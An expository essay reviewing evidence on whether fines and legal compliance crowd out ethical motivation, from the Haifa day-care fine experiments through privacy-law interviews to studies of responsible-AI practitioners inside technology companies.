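The best-known evidence that a fine can backfire comes from Gneezy and Rustichini's *A Fine is a Price* (2000). From January to June 1998, they recorded how many parents collected their children late from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents had not arrived. The contract did not mention a penalty for lateness.

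After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels, then worth a little under three dollars, for parents who came more than ten minutes late. The other four centres were the control group. A babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour, so the fine was modest but not trivial. At the start of the seventeenth week, the six centres dropped the fine without explanation. The averages below are calculated from the figures for each centre.

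| Late arrivals per centre per week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled while the fine was in force and stayed high after it ended. Parents who had felt bad about keeping a teacher waiting may have started to see the extra time as a service with a price. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that people accept free help with restraint but buy as much of a service as they find convenient. They explain the continued lateness with another norm, "once a commodity, always a commodity", and admit that needing a separate norm for each fact is not ideal.

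Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation that does not involve morality. Before the fine, parents did not know what would happen if they were late too often, and the centre might have expelled their child. Parents could infer from the fine that 10 shekels was the worst they had to fear. Lateness rose over several weeks, as it would if parents were cautiously testing what the centre would tolerate. This also more easily explains the final weeks, because cancelling the fine gave parents no new reason to fear expulsion. They say their data cannot rule out either account.

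The two are hard to separate, as the engineer example illustrates. Suppose her moral reluctance to skip the check was 4 all along, and she also feared a 1% chance of losing her job, which she would count as a loss of 600. Her total was 4 + 6 = 10. A new law then sets the penalty at 300, she concludes that nothing worse will happen, and her total drops to 4 + 3 = 7. She skips the check, as in the first version, but her conscience has not changed. In this version, a credible threat of something worse than the fine would fix the problem. If the law had instead changed how she sees the check, the same threat might make her do it without restoring any interest in safety beyond that check.

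In *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) repeated the experiment with ten centres over 18 weeks, again with four as controls and a fine of 10 shekels. They also recorded each family's lateness and arranged that an outsider, Rubinstein, could call the managers and ask about the study. Lateness again rose at the centres that introduced the fine, and it rose further, by a statistically significant amount, after the fine ended.

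Families who were often late at the start increased their lateness the most. This counts slightly against the idea that fines corrupt the most conscientious people, although punctual families may have had no use for an extra half hour. The repeated result makes a fluke less likely, but the same two researchers ran both studies in the same kind of institution.

An independent team got the opposite result. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues gave people on Mechanical Turk short descriptions of imaginary cases based on the day-care situation. Respondents expected to be late less often when the centre introduced a fine, and their answers gave little sign that it had weakened their moral or social reasons for punctuality. In a second study, on reporting income for tax, fines also reduced misreporting. In both studies, responses returned to their original level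 once the fine was removed.

The two sets of studies also differ in their setting. Parents in Haifa had to deal with jobs, traffic and a teacher they saw every day, and they had weeks to find out how the centre would react. The online respondents had to imagine all of this. If lateness rose because parents slowly learned that nothing worse would happen, a survey could easily miss it. People may also expect to respond sensibly to a fine but then decide, when they are busy, that being late is worth 10 shekels. One advantage of the surveys is that Metcalf and colleagues could ask people for their reasons, whereas reasons in the first day-care study had to be inferred from counts of late arrivals.

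Gneezy and Rustichini's results remain good evidence that a small fine can backfire, but the surveys give reason not to assume that fines usually do. Gneezy and Rustichini themselves accept that a large enough fine would reduce lateness.

Technology firms differ from day-care centres in ways that could weaken or strengthen the effect. A parent who comes late lets down someone she knows, while an engineer may never meet the people her product harms, so there may be less guilt for a fine to remove. Company lawyers are also paid to think about the cost of breaking rules, so a new fine would hardly change how they think. But designers who had thought of safety as part of their craft have more moral motivation that a fine could displace.

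### Managers and developers

None of these experiments tracked behaviour over time inside a technology firm. The two most directly about technology, one with managers and one with software developers, recorded what people said they would do. In a firm, a rule's effect might grow over months as staff learn what reviewers ask for, or fade by the next product launch.

*Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised online experiment with more than a thousand managers in the United States. Some managers read about the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a proposed law that would require large firms to assess their own AI systems. Others read about the agency that regulates their industry, about existing law on matters such as negligence and civil rights, or about California's privacy law. A control group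 read none of this. The managers then rated the importance of several ethical issues and said how much AI they planned to adopt.

Information about regulation led managers to give more importance to safety, privacy, bias and transparency, but it also reduced their plans to adopt AI. *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* (Lee, Larsen and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper on the same experiment, reports that managers who read about the proposed general law would use AI in about 16% fewer business processes. They also moved about three percentage points of a hypothetical AI budget into developing a strategy, mainly from employee training and software purchases.

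In this experiment, managers who read about law rated ethical issues as more important, whereas the framing claim, in its simplest form, predicts that talk of law will make people think less about ethics. Lee and colleagues found that managers of large firms who read a reminder of law that already applied to them became more aware of ethical issues and planned to spend a larger share of the budget on strategy. The reminder added no new duty or fine, so it probably worked by drawing their attention to something they had neglected.

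But a manager who rates bias as "very important" may be worried about the people it harms or about a lawsuit, and the rating would be the same either way. She also gave it just after reading a text that suggested regulators care about such issues. The budget is also hard to interpret because it had no separate line for ethics. A manager who put more into strategy might have been planning to interview users or hire a law firm.

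One finding fits the critics' view better. All four texts increased managers' concern about safety, but none increased their concern about layoffs and other effects on workers, according to *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, the researchers' own summary, published by Brookings. The researchers suggest that managers respond more readily to concrete, measurable issues such as accidents. Alternatively, managers may have taken the texts as a list of what the law covers, and a law on AI audits or privacy gave them no reason to think about jobs. The result on one issue can't show which explanation is right.

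Some rules carry no fine, like the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports the experiment that Corrêa and colleagues cite. Students and professional developers imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half learned that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The rest learned that it was based on the ACM code, and then saw a short version with a link to the full text.

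Everyone then responded to 11 dilemmas, drawn from online forums, an earlier study and two corporate scandals. In one, a developer could download company data to a personal drive to work at home, or stay late at the office. Among the professionals, 41 of the 49 who had seen the code would stay at the office, as would 47 of the 56 who had not (84% in both groups). The other dilemmas showed no statistically significant difference either.

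McNamara and colleagues note that a larger sample might have revealed an effect, and that several studies in other fields found fewer unethical decisions among people who had a code. Their control group had also heard that the company valued ethics, so the experiment tested what the text of a code adds to that general message. In terms of the simple model, the code left the moral cost roughly unchanged, and there was no fine. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that a written rule crowds moral motivation out or in.

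A news story may have had more influence than the code. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software made diesel cars run cleanly only when it detected an inspection. Nineteen of the students mentioned the scandal afterwards, and none of them was willing to write software that cheats a test. Students who did not mention it were more willing. McNamara and colleagues did not randomly assign knowledge of the scandal, so the students who recognised it may already have cared more about this kind of cheating. The researchers suggest that developers might make better decisions if someone helped them connect their own choices with the consequences of similar choices in the news.

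## Interviews on privacy law: two opposed accounts

Experiments can show how people first respond to a rule, but firms operate under a law for years. Technology firms have had broad legal duties for longest in the area of privacy. The EU adopted a directive on personal data in 1995, and in the late 1990s the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, began to act as a privacy regulator. Researchers have since asked people inside firms what these duties changed, and the answers seem to contradict each other. In *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan found that privacy officers at leading firms were doing more than the law required, and attributed this partly to the law's flexibility. In *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), the legal scholar Ari Ezra Waldman concluded that paperwork was replacing protection.

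### Edelman's six stages

Waldman takes his theory from Edelman's work on Title VII, the 1964 ban on workplace discrimination. As Waldman sets it out, legal endogeneity has six stages:

1. Legislators pass a vague law. Title VII bans discrimination without defining it.
2. Personnel managers and company lawyers tell the employer what the law means. They describe the task as avoiding lawsuits rather than ending discrimination.
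3. The employer creates policies, training, complaint procedures and a diversity office, and other employers copy them.
4. Company staff become the people who apply the law from day to day. A woman who thinks her manager denied her a promotion because of her sex takes her complaint to a diversity officer on the company's payroll.
5. The company uses its procedures to resist complaints. Some employees give up, and those who sue end up arguing about the procedures rather than the discrimination.
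6. Judges accept the procedures as evidence that the employer obeyed the law.

Judges gradually give more weight to an employer's complaint procedure. They first mention that it exists, later treat it as relevant to whether discrimination occurred, and finally treat its existence as enough. A judge who checks only that a procedure exists will not notice if the company never enforces its policy or if its review board rejects every claim.

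Vagueness is only part of the cause. The Supreme Court hinted in 1986 at the grievance-procedure defence it approved in 1998, so employers had a good idea which documents would help them in court, even though they were unsure what counted as equality.

### From vague duties to paper trails

European privacy law has similar gaps. The GDPR requires data protection "by design and by default", but Waldman complains that neither the regulation nor the official guidance explains what designers must do. A company that relies on consent needs "unambiguous" consent for ordinary data and "explicit" consent for sensitive data such as health records, and he finds no clear account of the difference. In the United States, the FTC expects companies to give "adequate" notice of how they use data but has never defined the word.

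Other scholars think the law is clearer than this. Kaminski argues that the GDPR's terms make sense when lawyers read them alongside regulators' guidance. Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argue that lawyers can work out what "adequate" means from the FTC's many settlements. Waldman replies that the FTC averages only about ten privacy cases a year, and that companies have time to settle into their own interpretation before any court rules on it.

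The next step is to narrow the duty to one of avoiding risk to the company. Under the GDPR, companies should consider risks to the people whose data they hold, and the privacy professionals Waldman interviewed at two industry conferences knew this. But a deputy general counsel told him that many of the programmes he had seen dealt more with "organizational risks", such as fines, lawsuits and damage to the company's reputation. A privacy consultant said that companies judge risk by the size of their footprint and "how big a target they are".

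Under the GDPR's rule on data minimisation, a company should collect no more personal data than its purpose requires. A team that wants to protect customers might decide that its weather app can use the name of their town instead of their exact location. If the team's aim is to protect the company, it might keep collecting exact locations and write a careful justification. Both approaches make a fine less likely, but only the first reduces the amount of data a thief could steal.

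Waldman grants that talk of corporate risk has benefits. The threat of a fine of 4% of global revenue persuades executives to take privacy seriously and gives privacy staff a place in important meetings. In Tenbrunsel and Messick's terms, the fine puts the decision in a business frame, but without it firms might not have discussed privacy at all.

Companies then produce policies, training, impact assessments and audits. The most familiar of these is the privacy policy, which companies first published voluntarily to keep regulation away. Several American laws later made such policies compulsory. Few customers read them. Waldman cites an estimate that a typical user would need 244 hours a year to read the policy of every website she visited. He also cites survey research by Joseph Turow and colleagues, in which more than half of Americans believed that a company with a privacy policy does not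 share customers' information. The company may in fact disclose in the policy that it does, so a customer who is reassured by the link is worse informed than if there had been no link.

Privacy staff share checklists and templates at conferences, and vendors sell them. A trade directory of privacy technology vendors listed 51 companies in 2017 and 192 in 2018, the year the GDPR began to apply. Waldman argues that the people who design these tools end up deciding what the law means in practice, and that many of them talk about privacy in terms of efficiency, productivity and reduced risk. Of the 13 compliance professionals he asked, 11 agreed with a New York executive who said, "we document everything so we have a log when someone comes after us".

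That answer is less damning than it sounds, because the GDPR requires companies to keep records, and a conscientious surgeon also writes notes in case of a lawsuit. The interviews show that staff value records as a defence, but not that staff would protect customers better if they kept fewer records.

### An assessment of Google

Waldman's best example of a symbol replacing protection is an official assessment of Google. In 2011, after a case about its social network Google Buzz, the FTC ordered Google to run a comprehensive privacy programme and have an independent assessor review it about every two years. In the first report, which covered the six months to April 2012, the assessor found that Google had a process for identifying "reasonably foreseeable, material risks", a phrase from the FTC's order. The evidence cited was Google's own answers to the assessor's questions. The report concluded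 that Google's privacy controls were effective, based on the programme as Google's management had described it. Waldman had a redacted version, so the assessor may have checked more than the public can see.

The report is dated 22 June 2012. Less than two months later, according to a footnote in *Designing Without Privacy* (Waldman, 2018), Google agreed to pay $22.5 million to settle FTC charges that it had misrepresented its privacy assurances to users of Apple's Safari browser. The settlement casts doubt on the assessment's value. It also shows that the FTC did not treat a favourable assessment as proof that Google had obeyed the law, contrary to what the final stage of Edelman's theory would predict.

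Waldman's evidence for that final stage is generally the weakest part of his argument. His examples of deference come from the FTC and the text of the GDPR rather than from judges. In one case, the FTC mentioned that the online retailer Toysmart displayed a privacy seal from a certification company. In others, it judged a firm's security by the standards of its industry. These cases show industry helping to set the standard for judging firms, but the FTC accused the company in every one, so neither the seal nor the industry's standards had prevented action against it.

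Facebook, which was also under a 2011 order requiring outside assessments, is a better example. Waldman says Facebook could routinely lie to the FTC because the assessments relied on statements by its own officers. The 2019 settlement still allows the assessor to work entirely from documents Facebook provides. Even so, he writes that it "remains difficult to assess legal endogeneity just yet" in privacy, because much of the law is new.

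### What engineers said

Before he studied compliance staff, Waldman interviewed nearly 80 technologists, the people who build products, over 16 months in 2016 and 2017. *Designing Without Privacy* draws on forty interviews with technologists and lawyers in the high-technology sector. He recruited interviewees by asking each one to suggest more (snowball sampling), approaching strangers at conferences and writing to a mailing list. He does not claim that they are representative of their professions.

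Most of them had a narrow idea of privacy. Some equated it with giving users notice and a choice, and others with security. One engineer said many of his colleagues believed that "if I encrypt the data, it's private". Encryption can keep a thief from reading a record of a customer's movements, but the company may still have been wrong to collect it.

Eleven interviewees remembered hearing about privacy at work only when they joined. One of them, a web designer, got a five-minute talk. Fifteen designers said it was hard to take users' needs into account in practice, and several engineers had never met anyone from a privacy team. Several in-house lawyers waited for designers to come to them, and an outside lawyer said that she wrote privacy policies "for the FTC. They are the only people who read them."

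Former Google employees said a privacy team was supposed to work alongside designers but often reviewed products at the end, and mainly checked whether someone could hack them. One recalled a manager saying that "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead".

These interviews only partly support the claim that compliance displaces ethical work. The Google review resembles the legal review of the hypothetical chatbot, but in many of the other interviews, work other than compliance took up the time. A programmer who had worked at start-ups said that he had a thousand things to do and that privacy didn't get done because it was not essential to success. Others mentioned speed and functionality. Many of these engineers had never seen a legal checklist, so a checklist could not have made them stop thinking about users. One said that such a policy "would have been great". This fits the rival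 explanation that firms neglect whatever nobody makes them do.

Waldman also reports that companies that had faced strong regulatory intervention were more successful at making privacy part of design. That would be a case of law strengthening ethical practice. But the finding fits awkwardly with what he heard about Google, which had been under an FTC order since 2011.

In *Industry Unbound*, a book based on nearly four years of fieldwork, Waldman argues that many privacy professionals are sincere but that their employers constrain them. Managers move money away from privacy, separate privacy staff from other departments and make them report through people who can stifle their objections. Staff who spend their days on notices and pre-filled reports gradually come to mistake the paperwork for obedience to the law.

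On this account, managers displace ethical work because data is profitable. The law's fault is leaving so much of its enforcement to the company. If this is right, repealing the law would remove the paperwork without giving the privacy staff any more money or authority.

### What chief privacy officers said

Bamberger and Mulligan described their research as the first study of corporate privacy management in fifteen years. For the previous one, published in 1994, the management scholar H. Jeff Smith examined seven American companies and found that few paid any attention to privacy. Some had no privacy policy, and others ignored theirs. Smith blamed the law's ambiguity and recommended stricter regulation on the European model. The United States did not adopt such regulation, but by 2011 large companies had chief privacy officers, often at executive level.

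Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed chief privacy officers whom their peers had identified as industry leaders. They interviewed nine, according to a footnote in Waldman's 2020 article. Such a sample can show what the most admired firms do, or at least what their privacy officers say they do, but it reveals little about ordinary firms.

These officers treated the law as a minimum. According to Waldman's summary of the research, they found notice and consent of limited use in deciding how to handle data the company already held. They asked instead what customers would expect, and called themselves "stewards" of other people's data. They attributed their companies' approach to the FTC becoming a privacy regulator, state data breach laws, and attention from campaigners and journalists.

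The FTC enforces a general ban on "unfair or deceptive" practices, and over time it moved from punishing broken promises to protecting consumers' expectations more broadly. A privacy officer who follows only the written rules may therefore miss what the FTC objects to next, so it is safer to anticipate what customers would resent. Some of the interviewees owed their jobs to FTC action against their employers. Breach-notification laws worked through publicity, because a company that loses customers' data has to tell them and newspapers report it, which gives executives who had ignored privacy a reason to fund it.

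Smith blamed vague law for neglect, whereas Bamberger and Mulligan found that vague law left room for good work. Both may be right, because firms can ignore a vague duty without penalty if nobody enforces it, and in 1994 there was no active privacy regulator. The improvement between the two studies is some of the better evidence that law and publicity created ethical work in firms rather than displacing it. But the two studies covered different companies, and some of the apparent improvement may have arisen because Bamberger and Mulligan chose leaders.

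Bamberger and Mulligan later extended the research to Europe, publishing initial results in *Privacy in Europe* (2013) and then a book, *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), which covers the United States, Germany, France, Spain and the UK. According to the publisher's summary of the book, the more rule-bound countries, such as France and Spain, tended towards "compliance processes, not embedded privacy practices". In Waldman's account, German officers resembled the Americans and described a broader kind of privacy centred on users' trust.

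This comparison supports critics of compliance more than any other part of their research, because it links detailed rules to narrower practice. Germany, France and Spain were all subject to the same EU directive, so having a privacy law cannot by itself explain the difference. How each country applied its law may explain it, but five countries are too few to rule out other causes, such as differences in business culture.

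### Whether the accounts conflict

| | Bamberger and Mulligan | Waldman |
|---|---|---|
| Main interviewees | Chief privacy officers with a reputation as leaders | Engineers and outside lawyers, and later compliance staff |
| Period | Results published from 2011 to 2015 | Interviews from 2016 onwards |
| What counted as success | Officers' aims and influence, and how the company organised privacy work | Whether privacy affected the design of products |

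A company might have a chief privacy officer who has influence with the chief executive and writes a policy that apps should collect a customer's location only when the customer would expect it. An engineer at the same company, who had a five-minute privacy talk in his first week, might copy code from an older app that collects location all the time. An interviewer who met only the officer would hear about a firm that treats the law as a minimum, while one who met only the engineer would hear about a firm where nobody mentions privacy. Both would report accurately, and the gap between the company's policy and its practice would be a clear case of decoupling.

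Waldman largely took this view in 2018. He gave examples of products designed without regard for privacy, including Snapchat. The app promised disappearing messages, but until October 2013 it stored videos in an unprotected part of the user's phone, where a recipient could find and keep them. He wrote that such cases do not challenge the earlier research, but he used them to question whether companies had "fully realized" the officers' vision. He chose the examples because they were failures, so they cannot show how common such failures were.

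Waldman criticised the earlier research on the grounds that privacy officers do not design anything. He called their methods, such as privacy checkpoints and impact assessments during design, excellent ideas, but thought they reflected "a rather superficial understanding" of how routines fail in organisations. By 2020 he had gone further, objecting to the officers' recommendation that each business unit be responsible for privacy, because a unit can meet that responsibility by filling in forms. He wanted companies to judge a unit's leaders by how much data their products collect and how easily users can exercise their rights.

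The complaint about who was missing from the interviews only partly applies to the 2015 book. IAPP's *Bamberger, Mulligan talk 'Privacy on the Ground'* reports Mulligan as saying that the research drew on "scores of interviews" and that the interviewees included engineers, lawyers, campaigners and regulators as well as privacy officers. The two accounts still use different measures of success. A company can have a respected privacy officer and privacy staff in every department, which would be a great improvement on 1994, and still sell an app that collects too much data.

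Both groups of interviewees also had reasons to give a partial picture. Privacy officers with a reputation to protect are unlikely to say that engineers ignore them. Engineers who spoke anonymously had less to lose, but an engineer who never met the privacy team cannot know which products it stopped. Interviews can establish what people believed and whom they talked to, but checking what a product does requires outside measurement, such as researchers have done on cookie banners.

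The two accounts disagree about vagueness in the law. Bamberger and Mulligan warned in 2011 that reforms to strengthen consent should not restrict the flexibility that had allowed better practice to develop. Waldman thinks the same flexibility lets companies rewrite the law, and several of the privacy leaders he interviewed wanted clearer instructions. For one chief privacy officer, a stricter legal minimum would support ethical work. She explained in 2018 that a specific requirement would let her tell the executive team, "look, we have to do this", which would make it much easier to argue for privacy inside the company.

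Separating rules about results from rules about procedure narrows the disagreement. Engineers can apply a ban on collecting location data when they design a torch app, whereas a requirement to complete an assessment before collecting the data gives a compliance officer a document to file. Waldman objects that too many clear rules are procedural, and the French and Spanish firms' "compliance processes" suggest that Bamberger and Mulligan saw a similar danger. Neither account gives much reason to fear a clear rule about what a product may do.

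### Privacy work under the GDPR

The GDPR relies heavily on procedure and on companies' own staff. Many firms must appoint a data protection officer, involve that person in all issues concerning personal data, and assess high-risk uses of data in advance. Waldman accepts that these duties are important, but he worries that a company can appoint an officer whom designers never consult, or complete an assessment without seriously considering whether to abandon the project.

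A former chief privacy officer from Chicago told him that the job can leave little room to act. The officer served "two masters", the regulators and the bosses, and a chief executive who felt that the officer had gone too far could leave the privacy office out of important decisions. The law can more easily require a company to have a privacy officer than make the chief executive listen to one.

By the time of *Industry Unbound*, technology companies had spent millions of dollars on privacy and hired thousands of people to work on it. Waldman argues that their work rarely had more than a marginal effect on product design. The growth in staff supports the view that law gives ethical work a budget, while the small effect on products supports the view that firms spend that budget on symbols. But most of his published interviews with engineers took place before the GDPR applied, so they cannot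 show whether it changed what engineers do. To find that out, researchers would need to return to the same companies and ask whether engineers now have contact with the privacy team.

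## Interviews and surveys inside AI companies

Waldman's interviews with engineers were about privacy. Researchers have since asked thousands of people who build, design or manage AI systems about fairness, safety and transparency as well. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 of these studies. In many of them, staff said regulation had made them aware of ethical problems and helped them get a budget, sometimes before anyone enforced the rules. Yet more than 120 of the studies reported that companies give responsible AI work low priority, and some staff feared it was turning into box-ticking.

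To support the claim that compliance displaces ethical practice, interviewees would have to describe ethical work that shrank because legal duties took its place, and very few do. Reports that ethical work has low priority are not enough, because a company that never spent anything on such work has none to displace.

### The review's method

Deng and colleagues looked for peer-reviewed papers published between 2018 and August 2025 in which researchers gathered evidence from people working in industry. They started with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and followed citations until they found nothing new. Two team members annotated the papers, and the whole team helped sort the findings into themes.

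Researchers interviewed people in 106 of the studies, with an average of 27 participants. Another 28 studies used surveys and 26 used workshops, with some overlap. Only two included a controlled experiment, and three used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher watches and questions people as they work. The evidence is therefore mostly what staff say about their jobs. An engineer can reliably report that she had no time to test a model for bias, but she is less likely to know whether complying with a new law had used up the time or the company had never set any aside.

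Most participants worked in Western countries. The review gives conflicting figures for the share of studies that included Americans (about 80% in one place and 38% in another), but only nine papers had participants from Asia. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft, and all nine had published studies that qualified for inclusion. They may have been inclined to see progress in companies like their own, though much of what they report is unflattering. Several research teams may also have interviewed staff at the same few large firms, so the number of papers doesn't show how many companies were studied.

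### Awareness and budgets

In studies published from 2019 to 2022, many developers had not considered fairness or explainability relevant to their work, and some believed their work raised no ethical issues. The main exception was privacy, which developers knew about because of the GDPR and California's privacy law, though they usually associated it with software in general rather than AI. These findings fit the rival explanation that ethical practice was simply neglected rather than displaced by legal compliance.

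Practitioners in countries such as Germany, the Netherlands and Italy were consistently more aware of ethical issues and often said they had learned about them from EU rules. Americans and Britons more often first heard of responsible AI through company policy or public debate. But these countries differ in more than their laws. One study of German practitioners traced their attitudes partly to the country's tradition of works councils, which represent employees.

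Four surveys compared how practitioners ranked ethical concerns, and privacy came first in all of them. Deng and colleagues attribute this to the strength of privacy law. The ranking does not necessarily show that the law has led staff to neglect concerns it doesn't cover. One of the four surveys, by Jakesch and colleagues in 2022, also questioned a representative sample of Americans, who gave privacy more weight than the practitioners did.

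Awareness of AI ethics seems to have grown since 2022, but most of the evidence compares different groups of people. A 2024 survey found more practitioners who considered fairness important than a 2019 study had, but the two differed in sampling and design. Vaast made a better comparison by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They perceived a general shift towards treating AI ethics as important, which a change of sample cannot explain. But the public release of ChatGPT and a long debate over AI legislation both fell between the two rounds, so the interviews cannot show how much of the shift was due to law.

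Staff who want money for ethical work often present it to managers as a condition of selling in a regulated market. According to Deng and colleagues, this argument works especially well in companies with an established legal department. It can also work before a law takes effect. Many of the papers indicate that companies wrote internal policies, created responsible AI jobs and set up reviews because they expected regulators to take an interest.

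For *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (2024), Wang, Datta and Dickerson interviewed 16 practitioners from 13 companies in finance, healthcare, entertainment and other industries between July and September 2023. One participant at a large financial company said it already followed much stricter rules than the law required, in case the law changed. Another, at an entertainment company, argued that firms that fail to act voluntarily are likely to face stricter requirements later. But a third said that nobody can predict what a future law will require, so extra work done now might conflict with it.

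Expected regulation can thus lead a firm to exceed the legal minimum or give it an excuse to wait. The EU's postponement of its high-risk rules probably strengthens both motives, because firms have more time to prepare but are less certain what the rules will require. Wang and colleagues also asked what had persuaded companies to invest in RAI. Respondents would naturally describe successes, so their answers provide little evidence of how often legal arguments fail.

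### Low priority and box-ticking

In the 120 or more studies that report low priority for responsible AI (RAI), staff describe shortages of people and time. RAI teams are understaffed, and managers assign engineers to build models before they assign anyone to test them. Product teams set the timetable, which may leave a few days for an evaluation that needs weeks. These shortages are worst at start-ups. In a 2021 study by Crockett and colleagues, people in small businesses recognised that they should check their models for bias, but the pressure to survive left them little room to do so.

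In these accounts, product work rather than legal work takes time away from ethical practice. This is evidence against legal compliance as a general explanation for weak ethical practice, at least before AI laws applied.

There is much less evidence of box-ticking. Deng and colleagues cite three papers in which practitioners feared that RAI work risked becoming a bureaucratic exercise, and a few more in which documentation had become merely a compliance task. They attribute this mainly to scarce resources. A reviewer with two days to assess a model may just fill in the form, but with two weeks she might find out whether the model works badly for older users. If they are right, a law that adds a form without adding time will make box-ticking worse, while a law that provides a budget might reduce it. The small number of papers does not show that the fear is rare, since many researchers may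 never have asked about it.

A few studies covered industries already subject to privacy or discrimination law, such as finance, recruitment and healthcare. Companies in these industries often listed fairness testing as a formal requirement but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it. This looks like decoupling, which persisted in these cases despite the law.

Even staff who run tests may learn little from them. In a 2023 study by Balayn and colleagues, many practitioners applied every fairness measure their software offered without understanding what each one meant, then picked some to try to justify the model. A report produced this way could satisfy a rule that requires testing. Deng and colleagues warn that legal endogeneity "may already be emerging" in responsible AI, but they base the warning on practitioners' worries and the history of employment and privacy law, not on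 any measurement of products.

Law can also obstruct ethical work directly. In every study of healthcare in the review, privacy and compliance rules made it hard for developers to share data with clinicians, even though clinicians were best placed to spot a dangerous error. Restrictions on collecting data about race or gender make it hard to check whether a system treats groups differently. One practitioner interviewed by Wang and colleagues worked around this by collecting people's pronouns instead of their gender. Removing such obstacles would take a change in the law rather than more money or staff. The EU made such a change when it allowed firms to process sensitive data to find and correct bias.

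### Developers in 2019

Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2019) interviewed six people at five companies for *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, an early study of how developers thought about responsibility. The companies ranged from a healthcare software firm with fewer than 25 employees to a vehicle manufacturer with more than 25,000. All six interviewees agreed that ethics was useful to their organisation, but said their AI development practices did not take it into account.

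The interviewers mostly avoided the word "ethics" and asked practical questions, such as how well the team documented its decisions. Vakkuri and colleagues concluded that developers typically approached responsibility in terms of finances, customer relations or legislation. Developers thought of harm mainly as physical injury and tended to ignore social effects. They also left the main responsibility with the user, because they thought a doctor or factory worker should judge the system's advice critically. Yet the developers thought users would gain little from technical details of how the system worked.

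The development lead at the healthcare firm said that because the regulations were so clear, the team would "think about these things [ethics] even less". This remark supports the critics' case against compliance, but Vakkuri and colleagues concluded from the same interview that regulation forces developers to take ethical issues into account and makes them more aware of those issues.

Both readings have some support. All the companies worried that their developers might not understand how their systems reached decisions. The healthcare team, citing legislation, studied its system's training data. Vakkuri and colleagues could identify no action taken by two of the other respondents, who cited only the needs of the project or company. So the healthcare team may have done more despite reflecting less. Its development lead also expressed a more personal sense of responsibility than the others,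 because some users' well-being depended on the product, so clear rules had evidently not eliminated moral motivation. One person's account cannot show what the team would have thought about without regulation.

Later interviewers also found developers who regarded preventing harm as someone else's job. Wang and colleagues cite work by Widder and Nafus on this point, and one of their own participants, at a manufacturing company, described engineers agreeing with the legal department that "we just make stuff". A legal department can encourage this attitude by telling engineers that the company isn't liable for customers' misuse. But engineers could also adopt it on their own, since it spares them work.

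### Ethics staff without authority

By 2022, large technology companies employed specialists in AI ethics, and researchers began to ask what these specialists could change. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues contacted more than 150 people and carried out 25 interviews, 21 of them with people who worked on responsible AI. Many refused, some because they had signed non-disclosure agreements or because company lawyers had advised against taking part. The interviews may therefore leave out the staff with the most to hide or to fear.

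Colleagues were mostly friendly to the ethics workers but did not have to follow their advice. Product managers controlled the resources and wanted to launch on time. Managers judged staff by numerical targets for revenue or user activity, and an ethics worker who wanted to slow a product down had to prove that the company would otherwise lose more money. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the personal relationships the work depended on; one intern had three bosses in three months.

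Ali and colleagues call this decoupling, and a small check they ran supports them. They asked ten product managers at large technology companies whether they knew of a responsible AI team at their firm. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team. Compliance could not have displaced ethics at these companies, because there was little law to comply with on most of the issues involved.

One exchange suggests that people can treat responsibility as compliance even without a law. An ethics worker recommended software that shows how well a model performs for different groups of people, and engineers asked what score would pass: "Is it 80%? 85%?" Usually there was no legal standard or obvious answer. The engineers wanted a minimum they could meet and then stop thinking about. That attitude may have come from ordinary engineering habits rather than from law, but a law with a numerical threshold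 would give them the kind of minimum they wanted.

The interviewees mostly wanted more rules. They agreed that regulation would make executives take ethics seriously, particularly if it carried financial penalties, and several said it would settle questions that individual employees now had to decide alone. They worried that uniform requirements could do harm, for instance by obliging every platform to collect demographic data. They said a checklist would not necessarily fix anything, but it could bring a product to the attention of an expert who might then start a proper conversation with the team. Ethics staff have an interest in rules that would give them more power, but they also know how little they achieved by persuasion.

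### Minimum viable ethics

*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) provides the clearest evidence of displacement. Its title adapts the term "minimum viable product", the simplest version of a product that a company can release. Between February and July 2023, the researchers interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked, or had recently worked, on AI ethics at eight technology companies. They excluded legal and policy teams, so the study records ethics staff's views of the lawyers but not the lawyers' views of ethics staff.

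Interviewees could get a product changed by arguing that the law required it, that the change would improve the product for users, or that the company faced a public crisis. The legal argument worked best. Half of the interviewees described taking guidance from legal and policy colleagues or choosing their projects by regulatory risk. One said that a single lawyer who calls something a legal requirement "will override any amount of executive disgruntlement and disagreement". Some companies had set up entire teams to document models, or to reduce bias in how they deliver advertisements, in response to existing or expected laws.

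Ethics staff had far less power on issues the law did not cover. At a company with well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, an applied scientist brought in before a major launch was told, in effect, to try hard and expect nothing: "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." Staff could generally measure a problem, because measuring it did not interfere with anyone's work, but they could not make a product team fix it. A manager who worked on fairness said that when a fix would seriously harm the product and the company faces no near-term legal risk, "there's just virtually no way to get that work on the road today."

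Three interviewees went beyond that remark about neglect and said that a significant part of their team's goals had moved to legal compliance, which left too little for work on explainability and users' control over products. One of them, who had worked on transparency and explainability before the shift, said that the team could no longer take a broad view of ethics and was now doing right by the company but "not for the people who are actually going to be using these products".

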